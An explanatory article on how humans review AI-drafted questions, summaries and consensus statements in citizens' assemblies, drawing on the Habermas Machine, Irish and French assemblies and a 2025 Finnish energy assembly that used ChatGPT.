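# Human review of AI-drafted options and consensus statements in group deliberation

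## What is reviewed, by whom and at what point

When a group deliberates with help from a language model, the model may draft some of the text the group works from, such as a question to discuss, a list of options, a summary of what people said or a joint statement to vote on. To guard against bad drafts, a person or panel reads the text before the group relies on it and may approve, change or reject it.

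Much of the debate about this safeguard concerns citizens' assemblies. Organisers choose members by lottery to mirror a population, and the members usually meet over several weekends to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide.

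Members do much of their talking in small groups, each guided by a trained facilitator who doesn't take sides. Some sources call this person a moderator. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) notes that in computing research, moderation typically means flagging or removing unwanted posts, while facilitation covers more active help, such as balancing who speaks and summarising key points. Facilitators were choosing what to include in summaries long before language models could write them. When AI drafts the summary, the facilitator checks the first version instead of writing it.

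### Where drafts come in

AI can produce drafts at every phase of an assembly. Organisers settle the agenda before anyone meets, and *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), written by the developers of one online deliberation platform, suggests that AI could prepare draft agendas for human experts to vet. In the learning phase, members read briefing material and question experts. A model can shorten a dense information pack or turn it into a podcast, and reviewers then need to check whether it kept the factual claims intact. It can also suggest questions for the experts, or cut the members' own questions down to a number the experts have time for. The questions it drops may never be answered, even though the shortened list hardly looks like a draft.

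Summaries come next. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received a facilitator-reviewed summary in their own language. The list of options and the group statement come last. The statement is meant to express what the members can jointly endorse.

These uses are no longer rare. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* describes a report by the OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung that draws on 50 cases of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries.

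The timing of a review affects what the reviewer can check. A reviewer can compare a final statement with the record of what participants said. A discussion question is written before anyone has spoken, so there is no such record to check it against. If the question's wording favors one side, every opinion written in response may be skewed the same way, and comparing the final statement with those opinions won't reveal the problem.

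### The Habermas Machine

The most thoroughly documented case of machine drafting is the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind that writes group statements. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The parties never talk to each other. Instead, the system works like a mediator who meets each of them in private and then proposes a text all of them might accept.

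A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes. Each member of a group, typically of five people, spends five minutes writing an opinion, averaging 65 words. A language model receives all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The researchers had fine-tuned this model on statements that earlier participants rated as high quality.

A second, smaller model then estimates how much each person would agree with each candidate, given what that person wrote. The team trained it on real rankings, split into pairs, using a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If a person's scores for statements A and B are *a* and *b*, the chance that the person prefers A is

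e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The program sorts the scores to predict how each person would rank all 16 candidates, then runs an election using those predicted rankings as ballots.

The counting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates two at a time. Majorities sometimes form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The rule then rates each chain of victories from one candidate to another by its weakest victory, and favours the candidate with the stronger chain. Near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the candidates.

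In the main experiments, the program ran this procedure several times to give the group several winning statements. Participants then ranked these themselves, under the same counting rule, and each wrote a private critique of the group's winner. The model wrote new drafts from the opinions, the critiques and that first winner. After another simulated election and another vote by the participants, they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

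Three sets of participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked a text they had put work into, the team ran another experiment with 245 people, all of whom wrote critiques. They then ranked statements from a version of the system that had received the critiques and from one that had not. The statements that drew on the critiques ranked higher, so the critiques themselves improved the text. An analysis of the wording supports this. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and they carried a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

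This procedure involved a lot of human judgement, but some parts received more than others. The table shows who checked each piece of text in the study and where another reviewer could be added.

| Text | Who checked it in the study | Where another reviewer could stand |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion questions | The researchers, before the sessions | A panel could check the wording for balance before anyone writes an opinion |
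| The 16 candidates in each simulated election | No one; the program dropped 15 of them on predicted votes | A facilitator could read a sample of the dropped drafts |
| Predicted rankings | No one during the session | Participants could see and correct their own |
| Statements shown to the group | Participants, by ranking and critique | A facilitator could edit them first |
| Final statement | Participants, by choosing between two versions | A panel could compare it with the original opinions |

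The researchers wrote 175 questions, used a model to generate 10,000 more from them, and after vetting had about 5,500 distinct questions. Their vetting criteria were safety, ethics, clarity and the potential to stimulate diverse discussion, and did not include even-handed wording.

The second and third rows are perhaps more worrying, because most of the drafts are discarded before any person reads them, based on votes predicted by a model. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the machine's developers accept that no model is likely ever to predict preferences perfectly, that it may do worse for people unlike those in its training data, and that such errors could bias the output in subtle ways. They suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them in real time. They also suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's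 first draft before sharing it, which is roughly the safeguard at issue here.

The study's comparison with human mediators doesn't show whether a professional facilitator would have written something better, because the experiment included none. The team recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. Tessler and colleagues call these mediators "nonprofessional". They received training in how to write a group statement, although accounts of the study sometimes call them untrained, and the team promised them a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred.

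The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length. The experiment had no critique phase, so it didn't test how a human mediator would have used the group's comments in a second draft. A set of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their scores showed no statistical difference on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or whether it included the minority view.

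Those last two measures are the closest to what a reviewer would care about. The comparison supports the claim that a model trained for the job writes a somewhat more agreeable first draft than a briefly trained member of the public. That claim doesn't extend to professional facilitators. It also doesn't cover a facilitator who corrects a machine's draft, because no group in the experiment worked that way.

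### Four powers a reviewer may hold

A human reviewer may be able to approve or reject a draft, edit it, choose among several drafts, or send a draft back with comments. Many designs combine these powers, and designs differ in how much they let the reviewer influence the result.

A reviewer's narrowest job is to approve or reject a draft. *Designing Human-GenAI Interaction for cMOOC Discussion Facilitation* (2026) describes an online course in which software drafted 625 replies for the discussion forum over two weeks. Human facilitators accepted or rejected each reply before it could appear. They considered whether it fitted its assigned role, whether it suited the exchange and whether its facts were plausible. Unlike members of an assembly, the forum's participants were not trying to agree on a shared text, but the course still shows how much work this kind of review can involve. The facilitators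 made about 45 decisions a day while still working out the exact grounds for rejection with the researchers.

A reviewer who can edit is able to fix a draft that is mostly right. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave people in divisive online political conversations an assistant that suggested wording for their messages, and they could accept, modify or ignore each suggestion. In a randomised trial, the partners of people who had the assistant reported better conversations, and policy positions did not shift. But these users were editing their own messages and knew what they meant, whereas a facilitator who edits a group statement is rewording what other people meant. Unless someone records the changes, the group won't know which words came from the model and which from the facilitator.

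Participants chose among drafts when they ranked the Habermas Machine's statements. Comparing drafts makes a missing point easier to notice, because another draft may include it. But if all the drafts share a fault, the chosen one will have it too. This is a concern with the Habermas Machine, whose developers built in no mechanism to vary the candidates beyond preventing exact duplicates.

When a reviewer sends a draft back, as participants did with their critiques, the model does the rewriting. The reviewer has to describe the fault in words, and the new draft needs to be checked again in full because it may contain a different fault.

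In the terms used here, the machine's participants were already a panel of reviewers, who could choose statements or send them back but could not edit them. They could not really reject them either, because one statement would still win even if a person rated them all low. The developers' later paper describes the machine's outputs as proposals that people may ultimately approve or reject. For that to be true in practice, a procedure needs a "none of these" option on the ballot and a plan for what happens if it wins.

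### The case for review

The most obvious reason to have a person check the drafts is that language models make up claims, carry biases from their training data, and can leave out points that participants care about. Someone who was present for the discussion may notice these problems. In the fuller version of the proposal, staff check a generated text before it enters the discussion, and participants then comment on it and correct it. The machine's developers also write that AI in democratic processes will require ongoing monitoring and human intervention for cases where a system departs from its goals.

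Another reason concerns what a group can undo. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* is most cautious where AI could affect a conversation irreversibly, and it requires a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussions. It treats experiments with analysing the outcomes afterwards as relatively safe. The caution about live discussions seems right, since people can't unhear a summary that has been read out to them. The claim about later analysis is more doubtful if that analysis is what reaches the government that commissioned the assembly, because by then the members may have gone home, leaving nobody to object.

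Chwalisz and colleagues argue that an assembly is also where people practise the skills of deciding things together, so they judge a tool by its effect on those skills. They use David Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive tools to separate AI that supports a group's work from AI that replaces it. A tool is complementary if people keep the ability once the tool is gone, as people who trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without it. It is competitive if the ability fades.

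They see almost no drawback to using AI for transcription and translation. They consider a first-pass summary a real loss, because it does some of the work participants could have done, but one that may be acceptable if the group can then question and revise the summary. They object to handing the transcripts to a model and presenting the result to the group as "what you said". One facilitator told them that clustering ideas into themes "is the heart of the process".

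The same machine-written summary can lead to a good or a bad outcome, depending on what people do with it next. The two main arguments for review therefore require different reviewers. A competent facilitator checking alone may be enough to catch errors. But if the worry is that the group stops doing its own thinking, the participants themselves have to examine the draft critically, because a facilitator's private approval changes very little.

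The evidence for the DemocracyNext position is thin so far. The paper acknowledges that few of these tools have faced the take-it-away test, so its verdicts rest on practitioners' testimony and reasoning about which way a tool is likely to tilt. Jorim Theuns, one of its four authors, is also chief executive of Dembrane, whose software produced the summaries in Esch-sur-Alzette. His role doesn't make the argument wrong, but the Esch case shows only that facilitators can review summaries in seven languages, not that they caught any errors.

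Review also gets harder as the number of opinions grows, which is when AI drafting is most attractive. Five opinions of 65 words each total 325 words, which anyone can compare with a statement, but 1,000 such opinions total 65,000 words, the length of a book. The machine's developers concede that with 1,000 opinions it is already difficult to tell whether a statement relies on opinions that nobody expressed. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, argues that human attention is the limit, because AI makes the mediator faster but doesn't reduce the reading and writing that participants have to do. Human attention limits reviewers in the same way.

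### The objection that checking the text misses the point

Some critics would not be satisfied by any amount of review. They object that a generated consensus removes the encounter between people that made the process deliberation. Chwalisz and colleagues make this objection specifically to the Habermas Machine. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, argues that the most meaningful democratic work happens in the friction between people, and notes that the 2024 study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, finds that the machine's design gives too much weight to agreement and leaves people a secondary role, producing opinions and grading statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection based on Habermas's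 own theory from the critic Volpe, who points out that Habermas never argued for steering deliberation towards consensus as its goal.

The machine's developers acknowledge in their 2024 paper that private mediation may lose nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships. They also see a benefit, because people who write in private feel less pressure to say what is acceptable. They report that agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after machine mediation, but did not change in a comparison set of 75 groups without mediation.

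That comparison is weaker than it looks because the unmediated groups never had a conversation. The paper's summary says they "directly exchanged views", but they only read and rated one another's written opinions. The experiment therefore shows that a mediated statement brings people closer together than reading one another's opinions does, but not how either compares with face-to-face discussion. Critics who value such discussion for its own sake wouldn't accept movement towards agreement as the measure anyway.

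Review by a facilitator can't resolve this objection, because it doesn't get participants talking to each other. Having a panel of participants meet to argue over the draft would partly resolve it. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a group that already meets face to face and uses AI only for first drafts. The remaining question for that group is whether the checking works.

One question is whether reviewers catch slant, meaning emphasis, wording or omissions that favour one side compared with what participants said. A missing argument is harder to notice than an invented fact. Sætra warns that people who take machine-written text to be neutral may examine it less critically. No known trial has randomly assigned facilitators to review AI drafts and measured how much slant they caught, so most of the evidence has to come from other settings.

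The second question, about the reviewers, is whether review restores the human influence over the agenda that machine drafting was supposed to reduce. Part of the appeal of machine drafting was that a mediator with opinions might no longer write the statements, and the outside raters did find less of the writer's own view in the machine's statements. But a facilitator who may edit or reject every draft regains control over what the statements say.

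## How citizens' assemblies control wording without AI

Citizens' assemblies had to decide who controls the wording before language models could draft it. A hundred people are too many to write together, so someone has to write the first draft, and that person gains some influence over what the group ends up saying. Assemblies limit this influence mainly by having different people draft and approve the text, though they differ on who should do each.

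The simplest rule is that members write everything. The Australian foundation newDemocracy recommends a blank page, where members write their own report instead of commenting on one prepared by officials. Kyle Redman and Lyn Carson discuss how a randomly selected group can turn its common ground into a coherent report in one of newDemocracy's *Research and Development Notes*. Shared Future's *Climate Assemblies and Juries* (2020) describes assemblies and juries of 20 to 150 people who also write their own recommendations, while a stakeholder panel checks that the process is balanced. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organisers, instead leaves the final report to the organisation that runs the assembly.

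Even when members write the text themselves, small groups produce overlapping proposals that somebody has to merge. Two proposals that look alike may differ by a word that mattered a great deal to the people who chose it.

### From members' suggestions to a ballot paper

Ireland's national assemblies leave most of the drafting to officials and then let members amend the result. In April 2017, at a meeting chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy, members voted on the Eighth Amendment (Article 40.3.3), the part of the Irish constitution that gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. The unusually full transcript of the meeting shows who handled the wording at each step (Citizens' Assembly, 2017).

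| Step | Who wrote the words | Who could still change them |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions for the ballot | Members, on feedback forms | The secretariat, when it merged them |
| Draft ballot papers | The chair and secretariat, with a group of expert lawyers | A steering group, through its comments |
| Discussion at the tables | Members, who could propose amendments | The chair and the lawyers, who reworked the proposals |
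| Vote on the wording | No one | Members, by show of hands, but only between versions the chair put to them |
| Secret ballot | No one | No one |

Laffoy guessed that the drafters had spent about 15 hours on the ballot papers. Members received the draft before Easter and then went through it one ballot at a time, because the result of each ballot determined which came next. On the first, 79 of the 91 members present voted against keeping the article in full. On the second, they voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than simply delete it.

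The third ballot concerned who should decide the law on abortion. One option would add a clause giving parliament explicit power to legislate, while the other would address the matter in the constitution itself, limiting what parliament could do. In *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 3*, Laffoy (2017) presented both options as covering "termination of pregnancy and any rights of the unborn".

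After the tables had discussed this draft, a member named Fionnuala said her table found it "a bit worrying" that the mother's rights were missing. Her table had noticed that the original article mentioned the mother. One of the lawyers agreed that adding them would make the options more balanced, and the final ballot, the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 3* (2017), includes "any rights of the pregnant woman". In this one case, ordinary participants, who had an older text to compare the draft with, caught an omission that the lawyers, the secretariat and the steering group had all missed when they reviewed it.

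A second, less successful proposal came from a member who wanted to delete "any rights of the unborn" from the option that gave parliament the power. The lawyers replied that a court might then find such rights elsewhere in the constitution and use them to restrict parliament, which was the opposite of what the member wanted. Another member objected that the two options would no longer cover the same subject. Laffoy first listed the deletion as one of three possibilities for a vote, then decided herself not to put it to the members, perhaps for good reasons.

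The amendment also introduced mistakes. Officials dropped the word "constitutional" from one option when they retyped the ballot, and some members voted before anyone noticed. Officials discarded those ballots. They then found that only one of the options said "new", and members voted unanimously to remove the word. Laffoy admitted that neither she nor the steering committee had spotted it.

Members changed more the next day, when they voted on the grounds on which abortion should be lawful. According to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly add 'socio-economic reason'*, the list grew from eight grounds to thirteen. The news site The Journal reported that an earlier draft had mentioned only a "serious risk" to the mother, and that members added questions about a "risk". Leaving out "serious" could make a large difference in law.

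The same assembly took up the ageing population that summer and invited additions to the ballot earlier. The Citizens' Assembly's *Draft Ballot Paper* (2017) had a slot for questions that members wanted to add, and the secretariat asked for them before the weekend began. The Citizens' Assembly's *Sunday Morning Revised Ballot Paper* showed new and amended questions in red. The drafters had also removed some questions as irrelevant or covered elsewhere, and these deletions were harder to spot than the changes in red. The secretariat warned members that time was short and that they might not hear every point of view.

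### Disputes over what surrounds the ballot

Members could amend ballot papers, but there was still a row over how the chair had introduced one. Before the second ballot in 2017, members heard a summary of a paper by the barrister Brian Murray (Laffoy, 2017, *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 2*). Murray had identified three possible legal consequences of deleting the article, and thought the most likely was that parliament would be free to legislate. Laffoy added that nobody could be fully certain of this, so the implications of simple deletion "would be uncertain". She gave no similar warning in her script about replacing or amending the article, although she did note that either option could lead to looser or stricter law.

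Members approved the wording of that ballot without requesting changes. In the afternoon, a member reported that 13 people across the room were concerned that the chair had put too much emphasis on the uncertainty immediately before the vote, without offering other legal opinions. Deletion would have won if six of the 50 members in the majority had voted for it, but the transcript doesn't show how the 13 had voted.

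Laffoy reread her notes, found nothing misleading in them and refused to rerun the vote. Other members resented the complaint. One, Frank, said "We're intelligent people" and called the idea that they had been misled a farce. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reported that the warning had persuaded one member, who was no longer sure the advice was correct. Amnesty International's *Organisation concerned at gaps in tomorrow’s draft ballot paper options* objected that the uncertainty had come up too late for proper debate.

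Nobody can now tell whether Laffoy's introduction changed the result. The members had approved every word on the ballot paper, but the complaint was about emphasis in a speech they had no chance to amend. A reviewer who checked only the ballot would have found nothing wrong. The script and the transcript are both public, so anyone can compare the complaint with what Laffoy said.

A similar complaint followed the 2023 assembly on drug use, where members ranked five options for cannabis. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly votes to end current approach to possession of drugs* (2023) gives the first preferences as 36 for legalisation and regulation, 23 for a "comprehensive health-led" approach and 10 for the status quo. Officials then eliminated the weaker options and transferred their votes, which added 16 votes to the health-led approach and two to legalisation. The Journal's *'There is no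 time to waste'* reports that the health-led approach won by 39 to 38.

One member then told the chair, Paul Reid, that officials hadn't explained the voting properly, saying that some people had marked only one choice instead of ranking several. Reid didn't accept this, since Irish elections use the same system. Bürgerrat's *Citizens' assembly wants to improve Irish drug policy* quotes another member, Kerry Anne Lawless, as saying that more than 15 members had been confused and that the chair would not even let the assembly discuss a rerun. Because the margin was one vote, the ballot instructions could have mattered as much as the wording of any option.

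### Legal drafting in France

In the French citizens' convention on climate, which began in 2019, a legal committee turned the members' proposals into draft laws and decrees. Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique* (2020) explains how the committee worked and lists its ten members and their jobs. The committee included a senior member of France's highest administrative court, a lecturer in public law and an official from the environment ministry.

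The committee started from the documents the convention's working groups had produced and written summaries of their debates. The whole committee reviewed each draft, then discussed it with the facilitators and clarified some of the texts. Where a proposal lacked a date or a tax rate, the drafters marked the gap with square brackets. They crossed out the parts of existing law to be removed and printed new words in violet. Most drafts came with notes explaining the reasoning. These markings and notes help a reader see which choices were the drafters' own.

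Some of those choices did more than tidy the wording. The committee acknowledges that it sometimes kept the citizens' intention but not their exact words, because those words could not fit into existing law. It also says that judging whether proposals were wise or easy to carry out was outside its mandate, yet it sometimes offered variants that it thought were more likely to be put into effect. Writing such a variant seems to require judging what a government would accept.

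The campaign group Attac complained that the committee had narrowed some of the proposals by staying within the limits of existing institutions, without saying how to remove those limits. As a check on the committee, the members met in their thematic groups to decide on its legal versions, under the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Règlement des votes*.

The drafts remained useful after the convention had reported. When the government presented its climate bill in February 2021, the committee compared the bill with its own drafts and noted the legal effect of each difference (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, *Analyse juridique PJL*, 2021). A proposal can lose much of its force after an assembly ends, and a precise earlier text makes the loss easier to show.

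### Briefing materials in Deliberative Polls

In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. A Stanford University centre now runs these polls with partner organisations. Participants don't draft a joint statement, so concern about wording is mostly about the briefing materials. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, describes an American event for which policy experts from both main parties and an advisory committee prepared and vetted a briefing booklet with arguments for and against each proposal.

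Using reviewers from opposing sides makes sense because each has a reason to object to wording that favours the other. It works less well when both sides overlook the same thing, or for people whose view neither side holds. Stanford's *Q&A America in One Room Climate Change* reports that participants consistently give the briefing materials very high ratings. Those ratings are better evidence of clarity than of balance, because someone who knows a subject mainly from a booklet would have trouble noticing what it leaves out.

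### Standards for facilitators and organisers

The most widely cited standards come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* has eleven headings, two of which bear directly on wording. Under integrity, the OECD asks that a coordinating team at arm's length from the commissioning public authority have the final say on how to run the process. Under group deliberation, it asks for skilled facilitation that gives every participant an opportunity to speak. It doesn't define "skilled" there, and none of the eleven headings is about fidelity to members' words. Assemblies have had to find their own ways to protect those words, for example through the Irish vote on ballot wording.

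Irish assemblies use professional facilitators and note-takers, who according to the Citizens' Assembly play a crucial role in keeping the deliberation fair. In 2017 they left the room while members voted. They still had some influence over what members heard, because they read out many of the members' questions. One table's facilitator said that the wording of a question, but not its substance, had changed since the member handed it in. The member was presumably satisfied with the change, but the transcript doesn't record this.

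Independence from government is less clear-cut. Ni Shuilleabhain, who chaired the assembly on biodiversity loss, explains in *Reflections from the Chair* (2026) that the prime minister nominates the chair of an Irish assembly and seconded civil servants run the assembly, while parliament stays out of its decisions. She describes the chair as "both member and overseer". The chair in 2017 led the drafting, ruled on amendments and, under the Citizens' Assembly's *Note on Voting Procedures* (2017), would have had the casting vote in a tie.

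A chair who keeps a distance from ministers can also steer members towards what ministers would accept. RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly to vote on drug use recommendations* reports that Reid told members he hadn't discussed the process with anyone in government, but suggested they make the recommendations likely to have the most traction with government. This advice isn't neutral between cautious and radical options, though it may be sensible for people who want results.

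### What carries over to AI drafts

Much of this would work just as well with an AI-written first draft. A facilitator who edits the draft can mark the changes, as the Irish and French drafters did. Organisers can leave space for options the draft omits, recruit reviewers who disagree with one another, and let members vote on the wording before they vote on the substance. They can also apply the same checks to the spoken or written introduction, where the 2017 dispute began.

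A drafter who can answer questions is harder to replace. When a member asked in 2017 why the ballot referred to "any rights of the unborn", Rachael Walsh, one of the lawyers, explained that they had chosen "any" to avoid presupposing that such rights existed. A language model will also give a reason if asked, but the reason may be a plausible explanation composed afterwards. The French drafters also had job titles that might reveal their interests, which a model lacks. The nearest equivalent is to publish which model the organisers used and what instructions they gave it.

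The biggest loss from having a model merge the discussions at every table into one summary would be that facilitators could no longer check the whole text from memory. A facilitator who writes up the discussion at one table can compare the text with what people said there. The 2017 assembly had at least 14 tables, so each facilitator could have checked roughly a fourteenth of a merged summary. None of them could have confirmed that it was right about how widespread a view was.

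People who merge notes have the same difficulty. The French legal committee worked largely from documents, and compensated by consulting the facilitators and submitting its drafts to the members. But in an assembly without AI, someone has at least listened to each table closely enough to write the notes. If software writes both the notes and the summary, a facilitator may have spent the discussion managing who speaks next, and may remember less of it than people expect.

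Recording every table would give reviewers something to check against, but members may not want to be recorded. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, sat on the governance committee of France's later convention on the end of life. She told Democracy Technologies that, as far as she could tell, nobody had recorded the convention's small working groups. An AI tool that answered the public's questions about the convention therefore mostly repeated what the experts had said in the plenary sessions.

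David Mas of Make.org, the organisation behind the tool, replied that citizens in working groups usually don't want to be quoted. He suggested recording and transcribing the discussions but publishing only an anonymous summary. This would protect the members' privacy, but readers would have no transcript to check the summary against and would have to rely on the people who took part to say what was missing.

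## The Finnish energy assembly of 2025

In early 2025, a citizens' assembly in Finland used ChatGPT for some of the merging work that officials had done in Ireland and a legal committee in France. About 50 people spent six days discussing household energy use. The organisers collected opinions of the AI drafts during the assembly by asking members and facilitators, after each day, to rate the texts they had just worked with.

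Two ministries wanted to hear citizens' views on energy, according to the University of Turku's *Citizens' Assembly on Energy*, and researchers from the university and the Finnish Environment Institute ran the assembly. Jäske, Leino and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account, in Finnish, in *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena*. They helped organise the assembly and so were assessing their own work, though they are frank about what went wrong.

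The organisers invited 8,000 randomly chosen adults. Of these, 186 volunteered, and an algorithm picked about 70 of them to reflect the population. 53 or 54 took part, of whom 47% had a higher-education qualification, compared with 35% of the population. They worked in nine small groups, each with a trained facilitator. They met first on Zoom, then for a weekend in Helsinki, then on Zoom again and then for another weekend in Helsinki.

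The assembly had to write a two-part group statement. The first part would set out facts about the energy system that every Finn should understand. The second would make recommendations on four themes: moving electricity use to times when power is plentiful, the housing measures in the national climate plan, energy poverty, and energy advice for households.

The organisers chose the paid Teams version of ChatGPT 4o because it was affordable, met their data protection requirements and was easy to use during a session. Better models have since been released, and they may not have some of its weaknesses. Other weaknesses seem to have come from the instructions, which a better model would also follow.

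The organisers were the first to review a draft. They asked ChatGPT to condense the climate plan into 700 to 1,000 words of background reading, but it returned about 300 words that covered the themes rather haphazardly. They tightened the instructions, got several versions of about 500 words, picked one and added details such as the timetable for the next plan. Review worked well here, but conditions were unusually good. The reviewers had the source documents, knew the subject and didn't have a roomful of people waiting for the text.

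### Three rounds of questions to experts

Members put questions to experts in three sessions, and the procedure changed each time.

In the first session, on Zoom, each group wrote as many questions about the energy system as it liked. The organisers pasted the whole list into ChatGPT and asked for up to nine questions, one for each group. The host then read ChatGPT's questions to the experts. Jäske and colleagues do not describe any step where members or facilitators could correct these questions beforehand.

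The second session was in Helsinki and used no AI. Each group had to choose one question for each of two themes, plus a reserve, and could vote if its members couldn't agree. A group member put the question to the panel.

The assembly used ChatGPT again the next day, but differently for each topic. For energy poverty, it again condensed all the groups' questions into nine. For energy advice, each facilitator gave it only their own group's questions and asked for the two that best described what the group needed to know. Members could not reword these two questions and could only decide which to ask and which to keep in reserve.

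Members and facilitators rated the questions from 0 to 10 after each session.

| Average rating | First session (AI) | Second session (groups' own) | Third session (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members: usefulness | 7.90 | 5.59 | 4.43 |
| Members: clarity | 8.24 | 5.41 | 4.72 |
| Members: relevance | 7.82 | 6.55 | 5.85 |
| Members: diversity | 7.04 | 7.69 | 5.87 |
| Facilitators: usefulness | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
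| Facilitators: clarity | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Facilitators: relevance | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Facilitators: diversity | 7.9 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

About two thirds of the fall in usefulness, and four fifths of the fall in clarity, came between the first session and the second, when members were rating questions they had written themselves, so the first row doesn't necessarily show that they lost faith in ChatGPT. Members also disagreed much more about their own questions. The standard deviation for usefulness, which measures how widely the ratings spread, rose from 1.49 to 3.50. Diversity was the only one of these four measures on which members rated their own questions above ChatGPT's first set.

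The facilitators rated ChatGPT's first questions as useful as the groups' own and slightly better on the other three measures. Only nine or ten facilitators answered each survey, so small differences between the averages mean little, but the drop in diversity from 7.1 to 2.6 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

According to the facilitators, ChatGPT produced the same questions about energy advice for almost every group, so the experts' answers gave a rather one-sided picture. Members complained that their own very specific questions never reached the panel. In written feedback, several members called the AI's questions "too general" or too similar, though a few found them descriptive and "nice".

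A group that saw only its own two questions could not notice the repetition. Both might have looked like reasonable summaries of what its members wanted to know. Someone who read all nine pairs would probably have spotted the problem at once, but nobody had that job under the procedure. The ban on editing made this worse, because even a group that disliked both its questions had to ask one of them.

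Members' ratings of how general the questions were don't fit this account. On a scale from detailed (0) to general (10), members rated the third session's questions slightly less general than their own (5.87 against 6.76), while facilitators rated them more general (6.9 against 6.1). The people who wrote comments may not have been typical, or members may have read the scale differently than the researchers intended.

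### The critical questions that disappeared

The third session clearly failed, but the first is more troubling for anyone who relies on human review, because hardly anyone saw a problem. Members rated the questions highly, and their written feedback didn't mention AI. One facilitator wrote that the condensed questions covered the topics of the discussion fairly well, though they were a little more general than the group's originals.

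Researchers on the organising team who had run several such events noticed that critical questions, which challenged an expert's main message, had dropped out. So had questions beginning with "why", which ask experts to justify what they have said. One lost question was whether Finland has to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left.

Each of the nine questions could be clear, relevant and fair to its topic, but the set as a whole was slanted because it left out the objections that members had raised. In the second session, the experts faced questions that members had written themselves, and afterwards told the organisers that they had been put in a "tight spot". Jäske and colleagues conclude that experts faced fewer critical and awkward questions when ChatGPT did the condensing.

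Facilitators rated whether the questions were diverse, relevant, useful, detailed and clear. A set of nine polite questions on nine different topics could score well on all of these scales even if members could no longer recognise their own questions in it, and nobody asked members whether they could. The high marks therefore needn't be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because the scales didn't cover whether members' questions had survived, which mattered more.

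They may also have been badly placed to answer it, since each had sat with only one of the nine groups. The organisers had the full list of questions because they had to paste it into ChatGPT. Having the whole list probably helped them notice what was missing, as did their experience of how members usually question experts.

The evidence for the loss of critical questions is still thin. Jäske and colleagues give one example and don't count the critical questions before and after the list was cut. The organisers knew which questions came from ChatGPT. Nobody asked a person to cut the same list to nine for comparison, and a tactful official might also have left out the electricity exchange.

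The procedure may matter as much as the model. In the first session, the organisers, who published their instructions in full, told ChatGPT to list the most important recurring themes in the questions and then write up to nine questions based on them. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would tend to leave out an objection that only one group raised. In the second session, every group had a guaranteed turn, so a question that interested only one table could still reach the panel.

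The instructions also described the members as ordinary citizens with no prior knowledge of energy policy. This was meant as context, but it may have encouraged introductory questions. If so, checking the instructions before the session would have been quicker and more useful than checking the nine questions afterwards.

### What else changed between the sessions

The assembly used AI in the first and third of its three sessions but not the second. Comparing the sessions can't isolate the effect of AI, because too many other things changed along with it and no control group used the members' own questions throughout.

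Jäske and colleagues suggest that ratings fell partly because the topics became narrower. On the first day members were learning how the energy system works, and general, descriptive questions suited that purpose. By the third session they were dealing with energy poverty and energy advice and wanted specific answers. Jäske and colleagues also suggest that the novelty had worn off, and that members who had written their own questions the day before were disappointed by the AI's. They accept that their analysis can't directly explain the change.

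The setting also changed, from Zoom to a hotel in Helsinki. The host read out the first set of questions, but members asked the panel their own questions in the second session and again, about energy advice, in the third.

Some ratings with no direct connection to AI moved in the same direction. Members' agreement that others in their group had strayed from the topic rose from 1.75 to 3.28 and then 3.93. Their rating of how useful the experts' answers were fell from 8.73 to 8.15 and then 7.61. Worse questions could explain the second fall, but the decline began on the day without AI. Members may simply have grown more critical as the assembly went on.

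The third session's scores also mix two procedures. Members gave one set of ratings for the whole day, which covered both the nine pooled questions on energy poverty and the pairs on energy advice that they could not edit. In their comments, members mostly blamed the pairs, but the scores don't isolate the effect of the ban on editing.

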